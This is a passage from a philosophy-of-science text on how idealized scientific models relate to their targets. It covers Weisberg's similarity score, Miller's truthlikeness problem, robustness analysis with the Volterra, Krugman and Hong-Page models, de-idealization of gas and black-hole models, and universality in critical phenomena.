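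Weights make a bigger difference. Weisberg expects scientists to give most features a weight of one and a few special features more. If a judge gives discrimination a weight of ten, the score falls to 6/19, or 0.32. If another judge gives that weight to the residents' preferences instead, the score rises to 15/19, or 0.79. Weisberg hopes that background theory will settle the weights, but he concedes that in biology and the social sciences it often can't, and that reasonable people may then disagree. Jacquart (2016), in *Similarity, Adequacy, and Purpose*, considers different weightings of a model of a collapsing star for the same target and purpose. She also distinguishes how similar a model is to its target from how adequate it is as a tool for answering a question.

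### Counting depends on the description

Judges who agree about every fact and weight all features equally can still get different scores when comparing the same model with Philadelphia, because they can divide the features differently. One judge might replace "discrimination limits where people can live" with four features: banks refused mortgages, owners signed agreements not to sell to black buyers, towns used zoning to keep poorer families out, and housing authorities built separate estates. The model then lacks six features instead of three, and its score drops from 0.6 to 6/13, or 0.46. If the judge had instead split one of the shared features into four, the score would have risen to 9/13, or 0.69.

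She could restore the score of 0.6 by giving each of the four parts a weight of a quarter. But to do that she must already have decided how much discrimination matters as a whole, which is the kind of judgment the score was supposed to help her make.

Weisberg accepts that no list of features is right in every context. He also accepts that a model's score can change when scientists' interests change, even if they learn nothing new about the model or the target, because he thinks the relation between the two depends partly on what the modeller intends. That is reasonable if the modeller's new interests lead her to make a different claim, but they can't make the model better evidence for the same claim about Philadelphia.

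The philosopher David Miller found a deeper version of this problem in the 1970s, in attempts to measure how close a false theory is to the truth. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann says that it is cold, rainy and windy, and Ben says that it is cold, dry and still. Ann has made one mistake and Ben three, so Ann seems closer to the truth. Now call the weather Minnesotan if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is either both hot and windy or neither:

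```
         Hot    Rainy         Windy       Mistakes
Truth    yes    yes           yes
Ann      no     yes           yes         1
Ben      no     no            no          3

         Hot    Minnesotan    Arizonan    Mistakes
Truth    yes    yes           yes
Ann      no     no            no          3
Ben      no     yes           yes         1
```

Both descriptions give the same information, but the second makes Ben closer to the truth. Someone who grew up with the second set of words could find "rainy" as contrived as "Minnesotan" seems to us, because they would define it as weather that is either both hot and Minnesotan or neither. Preferring one vocabulary needs a reason beyond the count of mistakes.

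The claim a model is meant to justify can often supply that reason. If a farmer only wants to know whether rain will fill his tank, Ann's forecast is right and Ben's is wrong in either vocabulary, because the choice of vocabulary doesn't change how much rain falls. Judging closeness by the effect on one fixed outcome therefore avoids the problem. The problem returns if the claim covers several outcomes, because someone then has to decide how to weigh an error in one against an error in another.

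### What it takes to share a feature

A stricter judge might also object to the list for Philadelphia. Weisberg himself thinks that real people almost certainly don't follow the model's simple rule about neighbours. If the judge compares that exact rule with people's actual, mixed motives, one shared feature is replaced by two unshared ones: the motives, which the model omits, and the rule, which only the model has. The score is then 5/11, or 0.45. Calculating a score therefore requires first deciding when a feature counts as shared, and Khosrowi examines three possible answers.

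The first answer, that shared features are identical, suits some yes-or-no features but is too strict for most idealized models. Wendy Parker pointed out that these models could meet this standard only if features were described strangely. If a model's value for some quantity is off by 0.1, the shared feature would have to be "having a value within 0.1 of the target's value", which the target has whatever its value is. Weisberg replied with the second answer, that quantities need only be close enough.

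Khosrowi objects that there is no suitable scale for many features, including many mechanisms and categories such as having rational preferences. Even when there is a scale, someone has to say how close is enough. In one of his cases, engineers put a scale model of an aeroplane in a wind tunnel to find its stall angle, the angle to the oncoming air beyond which the wing loses lift. Physical theory gives them reason to think the model will predict this angle only if its scaled shape matches the plane's within tight limits. They can know those limits before any plane stalls.

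Economists also model markets with simulated traders who differ in how much risk they accept, how fast they learn and how readily they copy one another. They adjust these traits until the model reproduces known features of real markets, such as the fact that prices make extreme moves more often than a bell curve would imply. But there is no theory of how accurate the traders' learning speed must be before the model can predict anything else. Running the model with several learning speeds would show only how much the speed matters in a market whose other features may be wrong. Setting a threshold runs into the extrapolator's circle again because, as Khosrowi says, it requires some of the understanding that the economists built the model to gain.

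Khosrowi argues that appealing to an unknown right threshold can't explain why a model succeeds, because "close enough" would then just mean "close enough for the model to succeed". He adds that a single parameter may have no right threshold of its own, because the threshold can depend on the values of the other parameters.

His point about explanation is correct, but it is a weaker objection to closeness as a condition that a modeller has to check. It is almost true by definition that a gap is harmless if it doesn't upset the result, but this is still a useful test if she can find evidence about the gap's effect before she knows whether the model's result holds in the target. Engineers can often find such evidence for the wing, but economists have much less evidence about the traders.

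The third answer, that shared features are similar enough, seems unhelpful if the aim was to define similarity in terms of shared features, because it relies on similarity again. Khosrowi notes that Eran Tal raises a related worry about circularity. Khosrowi still thinks that similarity is sometimes the right thing to look for. Some models of DNA contain T-shaped junctions between strands. If a researcher wants a qualitative prediction of how the strands will move, "T-shaped" may be as precise as she can usefully be. A strict definition would exclude useful junctions and a loose one would include useless ones, so she does better to ask how alike the junctions are and then whether that is enough for her purpose.

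### Four kinds of sharing

None of the three answers covers every case, so Khosrowi proposes keeping all of them and adding isomorphism, a part-by-part match of structure. Categories might have to be identical, quantities close, vaguely defined features similar, and complex structures isomorphic. One model can relate to its target in all these ways at once. Weisberg had explained similarity by shared features, but Khosrowi treats sharing features as the basic relation and similarity as one way of sharing them.

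This helps with an objection in *Black Holes, Black Scholes, and Prairie Voles*, Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall's 2016 essay on Weisberg's book. According to Khosrowi, they doubt that a single relation such as similarity can cover the many ways models across the sciences relate to their targets.

Paul Teller goes further and holds that nothing general can be said about what makes a model similar enough, because the answer depends on the details of each case. Khosrowi replies that the kind of model and aim already rule out many answers. An economist who uses equations to predict the exact effect of a policy usually needs the relevant parts of the mechanism to be identical in model and target, and the numbers in the equations to be accurate. If she only wants to know whether the policy will help or harm, the model may only need to have the same main causes as the target, pushing in the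 same directions. Khosrowi thinks this holds for class sizes, medical treatments and bed nets against malaria.

Teller is still right that a modeller has to find out the facts of the particular case. Nobody in California could have learned that the state was short of good teachers and classrooms just from knowing that the mechanism must match. A modeller can use Khosrowi's general rules to decide what kind of comparison to make, but she has to study the place to make it.

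Khosrowi's proposal keeps Weisberg's weighted score, so splitting a feature into four can still change the total. It also doesn't always determine how much similarity is enough, and Khosrowi admits that where theory is weak, scientists may learn this only by trial and error.

Parker asked whether the score was meant to describe what makes successful models successful, the relation that models generally have to their targets, or scientists' judgements about that relation. Weisberg answered that his account addressed all three. Only the relation that makes models succeed matters for justifying a claim. A score could match the opinions of a whole profession perfectly and still be a poor guide if the profession were wrong about the target.

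### Nearby possible worlds

The philosopher David Lewis tried to explain idealization in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. *Models, Idealisations, and Realism* (Saatsi 2015) quotes his description of an idealized theory as false at our world but "true at worlds thought to be close to ours". For Lewis, a frictionless plane is a real part of some other world, and comparing our slopes with it is useful.

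Overall resemblance between worlds is a poor guide to closeness, as Lewis's work on conditionals showed. Most people would accept that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a war. But as Kit Fine objected in the 1970s, a world in which he presses it and a wire fails looks much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis responded by ranking the ways in which worlds can be alike. He put avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature first, and gave rough likeness in particular facts little or no weight. He chose this ranking to fit the conditionals that people already accept, so they can't use it to decide which conditionals to accept in an unfamiliar case.

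Another problem is that the distance between worlds can't explain why a model is good enough for one object and not for another. Suppose a steel ball and a table-tennis ball are dropped from a ledge. In the closest world to ours with no air between the ledge and the ground, the steel ball's fall time is almost exactly what it is in our world, but the table-tennis ball's is badly wrong. Both times come from the same world, so the distance from ours is the same in both cases, whatever that distance is.

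Saatsi calls Lewis's idea "but a start", because it doesn't explain why false assumptions help scientists predict so well. His own explanation is that a successful model can contain a truth less specific than its assumptions. In his toy example, a model has four points, each joined to the three others, while its target has six points, each joined to three others. Saatsi stipulates that, as long as there are fewer than eight points, some behaviour depends only on each point having three links. The model therefore predicts the behaviour correctly despite having the wrong number of points, as would any other model with fewer than eight points and three links per point.

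He gives another example with acquaintances, and it shows how far a feature count can mislead:

```
Target     Alice–Bob, Bob–Erik, Bob–Charlie, Erik–David, Erik–Fred,
           David–Alice, David–Fred, Fred–Charlie, Charlie–Alice

Model      Alice–Bob, Bob–Erik, Bob–Fred, Erik–David, Erik–Charlie,
           David–Alice, David–Fred, Fred–Charlie, Charlie–Alice
```

The lists have seven pairs in common, and each has two that the other lacks. If every pair counts as a feature, the model scores 7/11, or 0.64. But everyone on both lists knows exactly three people, so by Saatsi's stipulation the model's prediction is correct. A second model, made by deleting the pair Alice–Bob from the target's list, scores 8/9, or 0.89. In that model Alice and Bob know only two people each, so nothing in it supports the prediction, and the first model is the one to use despite its lower score.

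One objection is that this explanation is too easy to satisfy. Any assumption p implies the weaker statement "p or q", which is true whenever q is, so every false model contains some truth. Saatsi replies that the truth must lead to the prediction through the right laws of nature. Ptolemaic astronomers predicted the positions of the planets very well using circles upon circles, but on Saatsi's account their model doesn't capture the solar system, because no law makes planets move that way.

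The reply makes the account much harder to satisfy, and harder to use where it is most needed. In the toy example, Saatsi stipulates that only the number of links matters, and for a pendulum we can work out what matters from Newton's laws. Nobody can yet say with the same confidence which features of Akerlof's traders could vary without affecting the result. Saatsi is also explaining why a model succeeded, whereas someone who wants to rely on a model has to decide beforehand whether it will succeed.

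### Judging without a score

A careful judge can still assess a good deal about closeness without an agreed scale. Suppose a city ends the last official discrimination in housing, and an adviser claims, based on Schelling's model, that the city will stay largely segregated because of how people choose their neighbours. The judge should start by naming how the city would have to resemble the model. People who move must care who lives nearby, care enough for it to affect where they go, and have somewhere to go.

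It is best to make this list before comparing the model's output with a map of the city. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) argue in *Respects for Similarity* that the respects in which people find two things similar come partly from comparing them. Someone who looks at two pictures full of clusters will probably notice the clusters and may think less about how each of them formed.

Next she should rank the differences by how much they could change the outcome. The grid belongs near the bottom, even though it is the most obvious difference between a checkerboard and a city, because Weisberg reports that segregation appears in the model under many layouts, neighbourhood sizes and rules for moving. The strength of people's preferences belongs near the top, because Schelling's results changed greatly depending on whether people demanded that one third or one half of their neighbours be like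 them. A ranking has an advantage over a score, in which a dozen trivial matches can make up for one serious mismatch. A judge who works down a ranking meets the serious mismatch first and can stop there.

She should then say what difference between the model and the city would make her give up the claim. For example, she might say she will withdraw it if fewer than one in ten people who move consider their neighbours' race at all. The exact figure is open to argument, but choosing one before she sees a survey commits her to a test. If she can't think of any difference that would change her mind, she isn't relying on the model's resemblance to the city.

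Finally, she can ask other people to make the same judgement without showing them hers. A demographer and a housing lawyer could each list and rank the differences before they talk. If they agree, that is some evidence, though not much if both learned about segregation from Schelling's model. A disagreement may be more useful. If the lawyer ranks the refusal of mortgages first and the demographer leaves it out, they have found a question that banks' lending records can help to answer.

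## Checking the link with robustness tests, added realism and data

A judge who ranks the differences between a model and a city still needs evidence that her ranking is right. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* calls the remaining doubt "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting what a model identifies as causes to the causes at work in the target. For the engineer with the model of the bay, link uncertainty was the 0.28 probability that her causal factors were either not shared or not close.

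Sullivan distinguishes link uncertainty from ignorance of how the model works. Anyone can follow Schelling's rule for moving counters, and it gives the same kind of result on a computer as it does by hand with coins. But when Schelling published his model, nobody had evidence that mild preferences about neighbours helped cause segregation in real cities. According to Sullivan, researchers tested this only many years later and found limited evidence that such preferences are one cause.

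Modellers try to reduce link uncertainty by varying a model's assumptions, relating the model to something more realistic, and comparing it with data.

### Varying the assumptions

The biologist Richard Levins gave the best-known argument for robustness analysis in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). For systems too complex for any one model, he proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", by which he meant the similar results that the models all give despite their different simplifications.

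A model of fish and their predators shows what modellers can vary:

dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = abxy − my

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. The parameter r is the rate at which prey would multiply if nothing ate them, a measures how readily predators catch prey, b is the number of new predators for each prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall around the values x = m/(ab) and y = r/a. Fishing that removes a share c of both species each year lowers r by c and raises m by c. Average prey numbers rise to (m + c)/(ab), while average predator numbers fall to (r − c)/a. This result, that harming both species equally favours the prey, is known as the Volterra principle.

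Suppose that r is 1, a is 0.01, b is 0.1 and m is 0.5, and that fishing removes a tenth of each species. We can also add the crowding term from the logistic equation, with room for 2,000 prey:

```
                             Prey    Predators
Original model, no fishing   500     100
Original model, fishing      600      90
With crowding, no fishing    500      75
With crowding, fishing       600      60
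```

In *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) distinguish changes to a model's parameters, structure and representational framework. Trying other values for r, a, b and m changes only the parameters, and the algebra in this model gives the same result for all positive values, as long as fishing doesn't wipe out the predators. Adding crowding changes the structure, and the result still holds. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman changed the framework by replacing the equations with programs that follow individual animals, and still found the Volterra principle.

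Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that such agreement proves little about the world. A result shared by all the models must be true if one of the models is true, but modellers usually know that all their models are false, or don't know whether any is true. The shared result may then come from something the models have in common. Houkes and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Schelling's model in which residents look beyond their immediate neighbours. Even if a result holds however far residents look, we can't reliably infer anything about a real city from it unless we have reason to think that one of these versions describes the city correctly.

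Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, reply that a false model can have true parts. They separate substantial assumptions, which describe the causal mechanism the modeller is studying, from tractability assumptions, which she makes only to keep the mathematics manageable. If she has evidence for the substantial assumptions, and the result still holds when she replaces one false tractability assumption with another, she has reason to be more confident that the mechanism produces the result.

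Their example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one place. It has two identical regions. Farm workers can't move between them but factory workers can, firms produce more cheaply on a large scale, and goods cost money to ship. Industry concentrates in one region when large-scale production saves a lot, firms have strong market power and shipping is cheap. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Later economists assumed instead that shipping costs rise in a straight line, and changed the function that describes consumers' tastes. The two versions distort the economy in different ways but lead to the same main conclusions, and neither is clearly more realistic.

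Another change did alter the result. Krugman had assumed that farm goods cost nothing to ship. When economists gave them a high shipping cost, industry stayed spread over both regions even in cases where Krugman's model would concentrate it in one. An economist who wants to apply the model to a real country therefore needs to find out what it costs to move food there. Finding where a result fails can be more useful than finding another case where it holds, because the failure may identify a causal factor that she had left out.

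### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a modeller starts with even odds on a claim about the world, and a model is three times as likely to give a certain result if the claim is true as if it is false. One such result moves the odds to 3 to 1. If three models give it independently, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If the same doubtful assumption determines all three results, the second and third models add no support, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

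Even a modest suspicion of a shared flaw makes a large difference. Let each model have a 60% chance of giving the result if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Now add a 10% chance that some shared assumption forces every model to give the result whatever the truth is:

```
Odds in favour after agreement by:    1 model   2 models   3 models
Independent models                    3         9          27
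One assumption decides every result   3         3          3
10% chance of a shared flaw           2.3       3.1        2.7
```

In the last row, the third model slightly weakens the case. Three sound models would often disagree even if the claim were true, so complete agreement makes the shared flaw more likely. The modeller would need to learn more about the assumption the models share to get close to 27 to 1.

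Independence is hard to define for models, because whether a conclusion follows from a set of equations is a matter of logic, not chance. Kuorikoski and colleagues therefore define it in terms of what the modeller believes. She should have no positive reason to think that if one tractability assumption leads to a certain error, another will lead to the same error. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that the probabilistic independence their argument needs is unfeasible, and that even a more plausible revision fails in most if not all cases. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova had already objected that models are rarely independent in the required way, and Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) replied in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*.

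The condition does seem too easy to meet. A modeller who has never thought about what her models have in common would have no reason to expect a shared error, so she would satisfy it without any reason to think there is none. Models can also agree because modellers selected them for that result. Houkes and colleagues describe a suggestion that modellers use the Volterra principle to decide which programs to keep, discarding one that fails to show it in favour of a more sophisticated one that does. The surviving program's agreement would then be no evidence for the principle.

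The reply is still useful in this weaker form. If critics reject Krugman's conclusion because goods don't melt, an economist can answer that the conclusion doesn't depend on melting, but she can't give that answer about an assumption that every version of the model shares. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness analysis would have no value if the substantial assumptions had no empirical merit, so evidence about the target has to come from a source other than robustness analysis.

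### Diverse groups and expert groups

Lu Hong and Scott Page published a model in 2004 that people often summarize as "diversity trumps ability". Supporters of diversity policies have cited it in many settings. In the model, a problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and problem-solvers search the ring for a high value. Each solver's search rule is three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the rule 2, 7, 11 looks two points ahead, then seven, then eleven, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps would lead to a higher value.

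Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible rules by how well each did alone. They compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. The rules in a team took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, until none could find a higher value. The random team reached an average value of about 94.5, and the team of the ten best reached about 92.6.

The best rules tend to be similar, so the people who use them get stuck at the same points. A random team has more varied steps. Any given number from 1 to 12 is missing from one random rule with probability 3/4, and from all ten of the team's rules with probability (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. So on average the random team can take more than eleven of the twelve possible steps.

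However, its opponents are hardly experts, because the values on the ring are random. The height of one point doesn't help predict the height of the next, so a rule that does well on one ring has no special advantage on another. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) tried smoother rings, on which neighbouring points have similar values. Skill on one ring then carried over better to others, and teams of the best performers could beat random teams. Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski (2021) argued that the original task was too simple to show what ability contributes. They built a version in which ability plays a meaningful part and used it to study the trade-off between ability and diversity.

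These changes undermine the general slogan, but Hong and Page are still right that a random team can beat a team of top performers. Šešelja uses the case to show why modellers should test robustness before they apply a result widely. The later models also show why a manager should check, before she cites the result, whether people who solved last year's problems well tend to solve this year's well too. If they do, her problems differ from Hong and Page's random rings in a way that matters.

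### Communication among scientists

Kevin Zollman's result that less communication can help a group, which Rubin offered as a counterexample to a common belief, has been tested in more ways. The scientists in his model are like doctors choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor uses the treatment she thinks is better and updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If the new treatment is better but all the doctors give up on it, they get no more evidence about it and never discover their mistake. This is less likely in a sparse network, where each doctor hears from only a few others, but the group takes longer to settle on the better treatment.

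The benefit depends on how easily the evidence can mislead. Suppose the old treatment works half the time, the new one works 50.1% of the time, and ten doctors each try the new one on 1,000 patients. Even their pooled results will fall below 50% about 42% of the time. If the new treatment works 60% of the time, this will practically never happen, and the doctors lose nothing by sharing everything at once.

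Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) varied the parameters of Zollman's model and found this kind of limit. Reduced communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that the options differed little, studies were small and there were few researchers. A research funder who wants to use Zollman's result therefore needs to know how hard her field's problems are, which she can't learn from the model.

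Other kinds of models gave mixed support for Zollman's findings. Houkes and colleagues report that models in which researchers explore a landscape of possible approaches agree with his findings, but that AnneMarie Borg and colleagues could not reproduce them in a model of scientists who exchange arguments. Borg and colleagues then identified which assumptions in their own model were responsible, which helps to show what kind of inquiry Zollman's result applies to.

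In an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016), volunteers worked in groups of the same size on a computer task in which they built complex solutions from simpler ones. Some groups were fully connected, so everyone could see everyone else's work, and others were only partly connected. Members of the fully connected groups copied whoever was doing best and soon were all trying similar things. The partly connected groups kept a wider range of ideas and developed complex solutions that the others never reached.

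This is evidence that less contact can help a group, but it supports Zollman's mechanism less than the match suggests. His doctors go wrong because chance results mislead them about which of two options is better. The volunteers in the fully connected groups missed the best solutions because they had lost the variety needed to build them, which is closer to what happens in the landscape models. A funder who accepts that sparse networks sometimes help may still not know which process is at work in her field, and so whether larger studies would remove the problem.

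### Relating a model to something more realistic

Robustness analysis often replaces one false assumption with another, whereas de-idealization relates a model to something we have reason to think is more realistic. Philosophers usually trace the idea to Ernan McMullin's 1985 account of Galilean idealization, in which a scientist simplifies a problem to make it solvable and later adds the complications back gradually. If the result still holds, it didn't depend on the simplification.

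Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan objected in 2019 that this gives a false picture of how scientists work. Scientists often begin with a simple model and build on it. They seldom start with a complete description of the world and remove things from it, so they have no list of removals to reverse. Assumptions also depend on one another. Nobody can say, for example, which single assumption would have to change to turn Schelling's checkerboard into Sugden's Norwich.

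Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that nobody has a complete description to return to, but deny that de-idealization requires one. A scientist can justify using a model by showing that it is close, in the respects that matter for her purpose, to something more realistic, even if that is idealized too. They describe three ways to do this, with examples from physics.

In intra-model de-idealization, the idealized model and the more realistic one belong to the same family and differ in the value of some parameter. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of n moles of gas whose particles take up no room and don't attract one another. The van der Waals equation puts both features back:

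(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a measures the attraction between the particles and b the room they take up. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law again. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 and b about 0.043, in units of litres, bars and moles. At 300 kelvins, one mole in 25 litres has a pressure of 0.998 bar by the ideal law and 0.994 bar by the van der Waals equation, a difference of 0.4%. In half a litre, the pressure is about 50 bar by the ideal law and 40 bar by the van der Waals equation. So the comparison also shows where the ideal law becomes unreliable. The van der Waals equation is also inexact, but it describes real gases better and predicts that they can turn into liquids, which the ideal law does not.

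This method needs a parameter that the scientist can vary smoothly, and many models don't have one. Scientists can instead look for the same feature in a different, more realistic family of models, which Luo and Chua call inter-model de-idealization. For example, early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained a singularity, a place where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the singularity resulted from the assumed symmetry. From 1965, Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities arise under general conditions, without assuming symmetry. In their theorems, a singularity is a path through space and time that comes to an end and can't be continued.

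The theorems also assume that there are surfaces from which even outgoing light gets pulled inwards. Demetrios Christodoulou later showed that such surfaces can form from quite general starting conditions, so symmetry isn't what produces singularities in the theory. But infinite curvature and a path that ends are different things, and each can occur without the other. Luo and Chua argue that they are similar enough to count as the same feature in the relevant cases. All of these models also rely on general relativity, so their agreement can't show that the theory still holds where its equations break down.

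The more realistic model can come from another field. Physicists can define the energy of gravitational waves precisely only if they assume that space and time are flat infinitely far from the source. Henrique Gomes and Carlo Rovelli point out that the relevant quantity hardly changes when calculated at a large but finite distance, and that engineers rely on the same approximation when they measure the energy of radio waves with an antenna. Luo and Chua admit that one can dispute whether the similarity between the two kinds of wave is physical or only mathematical.

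Measurement de-idealization relates a model to a history of measurements, and the important evidence is how the gap between prediction and measurement changes as scientists refine the model. Newton's theory seemed at first to account for only about half of the rate at which the Moon's elongated orbit turns. This error led some astronomers to doubt the law of gravity, and Alexis Clairaut for a time proposed adding a term to it. He then carried the calculation to a further level of approximation and found the missing half, which showed that the error came from the simplified calculation and not from the law.

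By contrast, physicists gave up Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, even though it matched a measured constant to three figures and adding relativity to it explained further details of the light that hydrogen gives off. Other discrepancies had persisted through many refinements. Luo and Chua conclude that a long record of shrinking discrepancies can give a model some justification, even before anyone can explain why it works, but that the model can later lose that justification.

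McMullin was more suspicious of corrections that have no theoretical basis. Clairaut's extra term shows why, because it could have been adjusted to give the right motion of the Moon and still have been wrong. A shrinking gap between prediction and observation is much better evidence if the refinement that shrinks it has independent support or also improves predictions that played no part in choosing it.

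### Comparing a model with data

Calibration uses measurements of the target to set a model's inputs, which may be numbers or rules of behaviour. Šešelja mentions models of scientific communities with parameters drawn from publication records, and says that modellers of city traffic could make simulated drivers respond to congestion as real drivers do. Output validation compares a model's results with data from the target or from an experiment. One of Bruner's models implied that members of a minority can end up disadvantaged merely because their group is smaller, and Aydin Mohseni and colleagues later found evidence of this in an experiment with people.

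Calibration is directly relevant to whether the causal factors are shared and close. It can also make robustness analysis more useful. If a survey found that residents want between 30% and 50% of their neighbours to be like themselves, a user of Schelling's model could focus her robustness tests on that range. She would still have to test the rule for moving, because a wrong rule can give a wrong result even with accurate numbers.

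Modellers often calibrate in the other direction, by adjusting inputs until the outputs match past data. Two models can then fit equally well for different reasons. Suppose that each case of a disease led to two new cases at the start of an outbreak and now leads to one. One model attributes the change to immunity, and the other to people's caution:

```

Immunity    Caution
New cases per case at the start         2           2
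Share of people now immune              half        almost none
Contacts compared with normal           all         half
New cases per case now                  1           1
New cases per case if caution ends      1           2
```

The record of cases so far can't distinguish the caution model from the immunity model, however long and accurate it is. Holding back some of that data for a test wouldn't help, because both models would pass. But if there are 100 new cases now and people go back to their old habits, the caution model predicts 3,200 new cases five rounds of infection later, and the immunity model predicts no more than 100. A survey of how many people have antibodies would distinguish the models at once, because it measures the factor on which they differ.

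Modellers can check a model's link to a real system by comparing its outputs with observed patterns. Weisberg recounts a test of two theories about nomadic herdsmen in northern Cameroon, who negotiate with farmers for pasture. In one model the herdsmen considered only cost, and in the other they remembered which farmers had agreed or refused before. Real herdsmen keep up ties across many villages through repeated dealings, and only the model with memory reproduced this pattern.

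A model's match with an observed pattern is better evidence if the modeller didn't build the pattern in. In BEFORE, the model of beech forests with storms, the modellers chose a structure that allowed a mosaic to emerge but did not write the mosaic into the rules, so the model could have failed to produce it. Volker Grimm and colleagues, whose advice Weisberg describes, recommend making small changes to a model until it reproduces one pattern and then testing it on another. The first match is weak evidence, because the modellers would have kept changing the model until they got it. The second is stronger evidence if they haven't adjusted the model to fit it.

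A model can also pass demanding tests of its outputs even when nobody knows the causes behind them. Sullivan discusses Deep Patient, a machine-learning model that uses medical records to predict illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than its competitors. She compares such models with Schelling's because both offer only possible explanations until other evidence connects them to the target. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks the comparison is misleading. She argues that machine-learning models are already grounded in data about their targets, but that people don't know the causal mechanisms behind the patterns the models find, a problem she calls mechanism uncertainty.

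Which doubt matters depends on the claim. If a hospital only wants to know which of its patients are likely to develop diabetes, a record of accurate predictions for similar patients is good evidence, whatever the mechanism. But if the predictions depend partly on which tests doctors chose to order, they could fail as soon as the hospital changes its rules for ordering tests, even if the patients' health stays the same. A doctor also can't infer from the model what would prevent the disease, because cancelling a test wouldn't protect anyone from diabetes.

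## Models that share few causal factors with their targets

Every check on the link between a model and its target assumes that a good model gets the important causes right. Michael Strevens makes this assumption precise by dividing an idealized model into two parts. One contains the difference-makers, the causal factors without which a correct causal model would no longer imply the outcome. The other misdescribes only factors that make no difference. For example, physicists often explain why halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure by assuming that its molecules never collide. The molecules do collide, but in a thin gas the collisions don't affect this relationship.

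Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober are less strict and consider an idealization harmless if correcting it wouldn't change the predicted outcome much. The two conditions express much the same view, since the difference-makers are the shared factors and closeness means "not much difference". Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, calls this the standard view and argues that many of the best models in science don't fit it.

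### Arrows and fluids

The main example comes from fluids near their critical points. If someone heats a liquid and its vapour together in a sealed vessel, the liquid gets thinner and the vapour gets denser, until at the critical temperature nobody can tell them apart. This happens at 17 °C for xenon and at −229 °C for neon. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the density of the liquid, ρ, approaches its critical value ρ_c according to the rule

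ρ − ρ_c ∝ ((T_c − T)/T_c)^β

where T is the temperature and β is a number called a critical exponent. As Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, explains, β is about 0.33 for fluids with very different molecules. It has the same value for certain magnets, which lose their magnetization as they approach a critical temperature of their own, and for some alloys, whose two kinds of atom change from a regular arrangement to a random one. Physicists call this universality, and they put systems with the same critical exponents in the same universality class.

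The Ising model belongs to this class too. It is a grid of arrows that can point only up or down. Neighbouring arrows tend to line up, and heat flips them at random. Physicists invented it in the 1920s to explain magnetism, and it was generally considered a failure at that. It looks even less like a fluid, yet it gives the right exponent:

```

β
Van der Waals equation for a fluid           0.5
Ising model in three dimensions              0.326
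Measured in fluids such as xenon             0.32 to 0.33

Ising model in two dimensions                0.125
Measured in magnets made of separate layers  about 0.12
```

If an experimenter warms xenon from 1% below its critical temperature to 0.01% below, the van der Waals equation implies that the density difference between liquid and vapor will shrink by a factor of 10. The Ising model implies a factor of about 4.5, which is close to what happens. Unlike the Ising model, the van der Waals equation is about molecules, so anyone who chose between the two by counting shared features, as Weisberg's score does, would probably choose the van der Waals equation, even though its prediction is less accurate.

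### Why the details drop out

Physicists explain this success by renormalization, which means describing a system again and again on coarser scales. A single row of arrows shows how it works. Suppose each arrow agrees with the next one 90% of the time, and we remove every second arrow. Two arrows that have just become neighbours agree if both of the old links between them matched or if neither did, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Repeating the step gives:

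```
Removals so far    Neighbours that agree
0                  90%
1                  82%
2                  70%
3                  58%
4                  51%
5                  50%
```

From far enough away, the row looks random. A row that starts with 99% agreement looks random after about eight removals. The random row is called a fixed point because removing more arrows doesn't change its pattern. Every row eventually reaches this pattern unless its arrows agree perfectly, so the strength of the links doesn't affect how the row looks from a distance.

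In three dimensions, arrows can influence each other by many routes, and there is a second fixed point. At the critical temperature, the grid contains patches of every size, so it looks much the same at every scale. If the temperature is slightly above or below this value, the departure from this pattern grows with each step, and the rates of growth near the fixed point determine the exponents. Systems that approach the same fixed point therefore have the same exponents, whatever they are made of.

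When forces act only over short distances, the fixed point a system approaches depends essentially only on the number of dimensions of space and on how many numbers it takes to describe the order parameter, the quantity that is zero on one side of the transition. The density difference in a fluid takes one number, as does the magnetization of a magnet that can point only up or down. The magnetization of a magnet that can point in any direction takes three, and the magnet's β is about 0.37.

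### Whether these are shared factors

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014) argue that the explanation lies in an account of why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant, not in the features that such models have in common with real systems. They think an adequate explanation must answer three questions: why the common features are necessary for the behaviour, why the other details don't matter, and why such different systems have those features in common.

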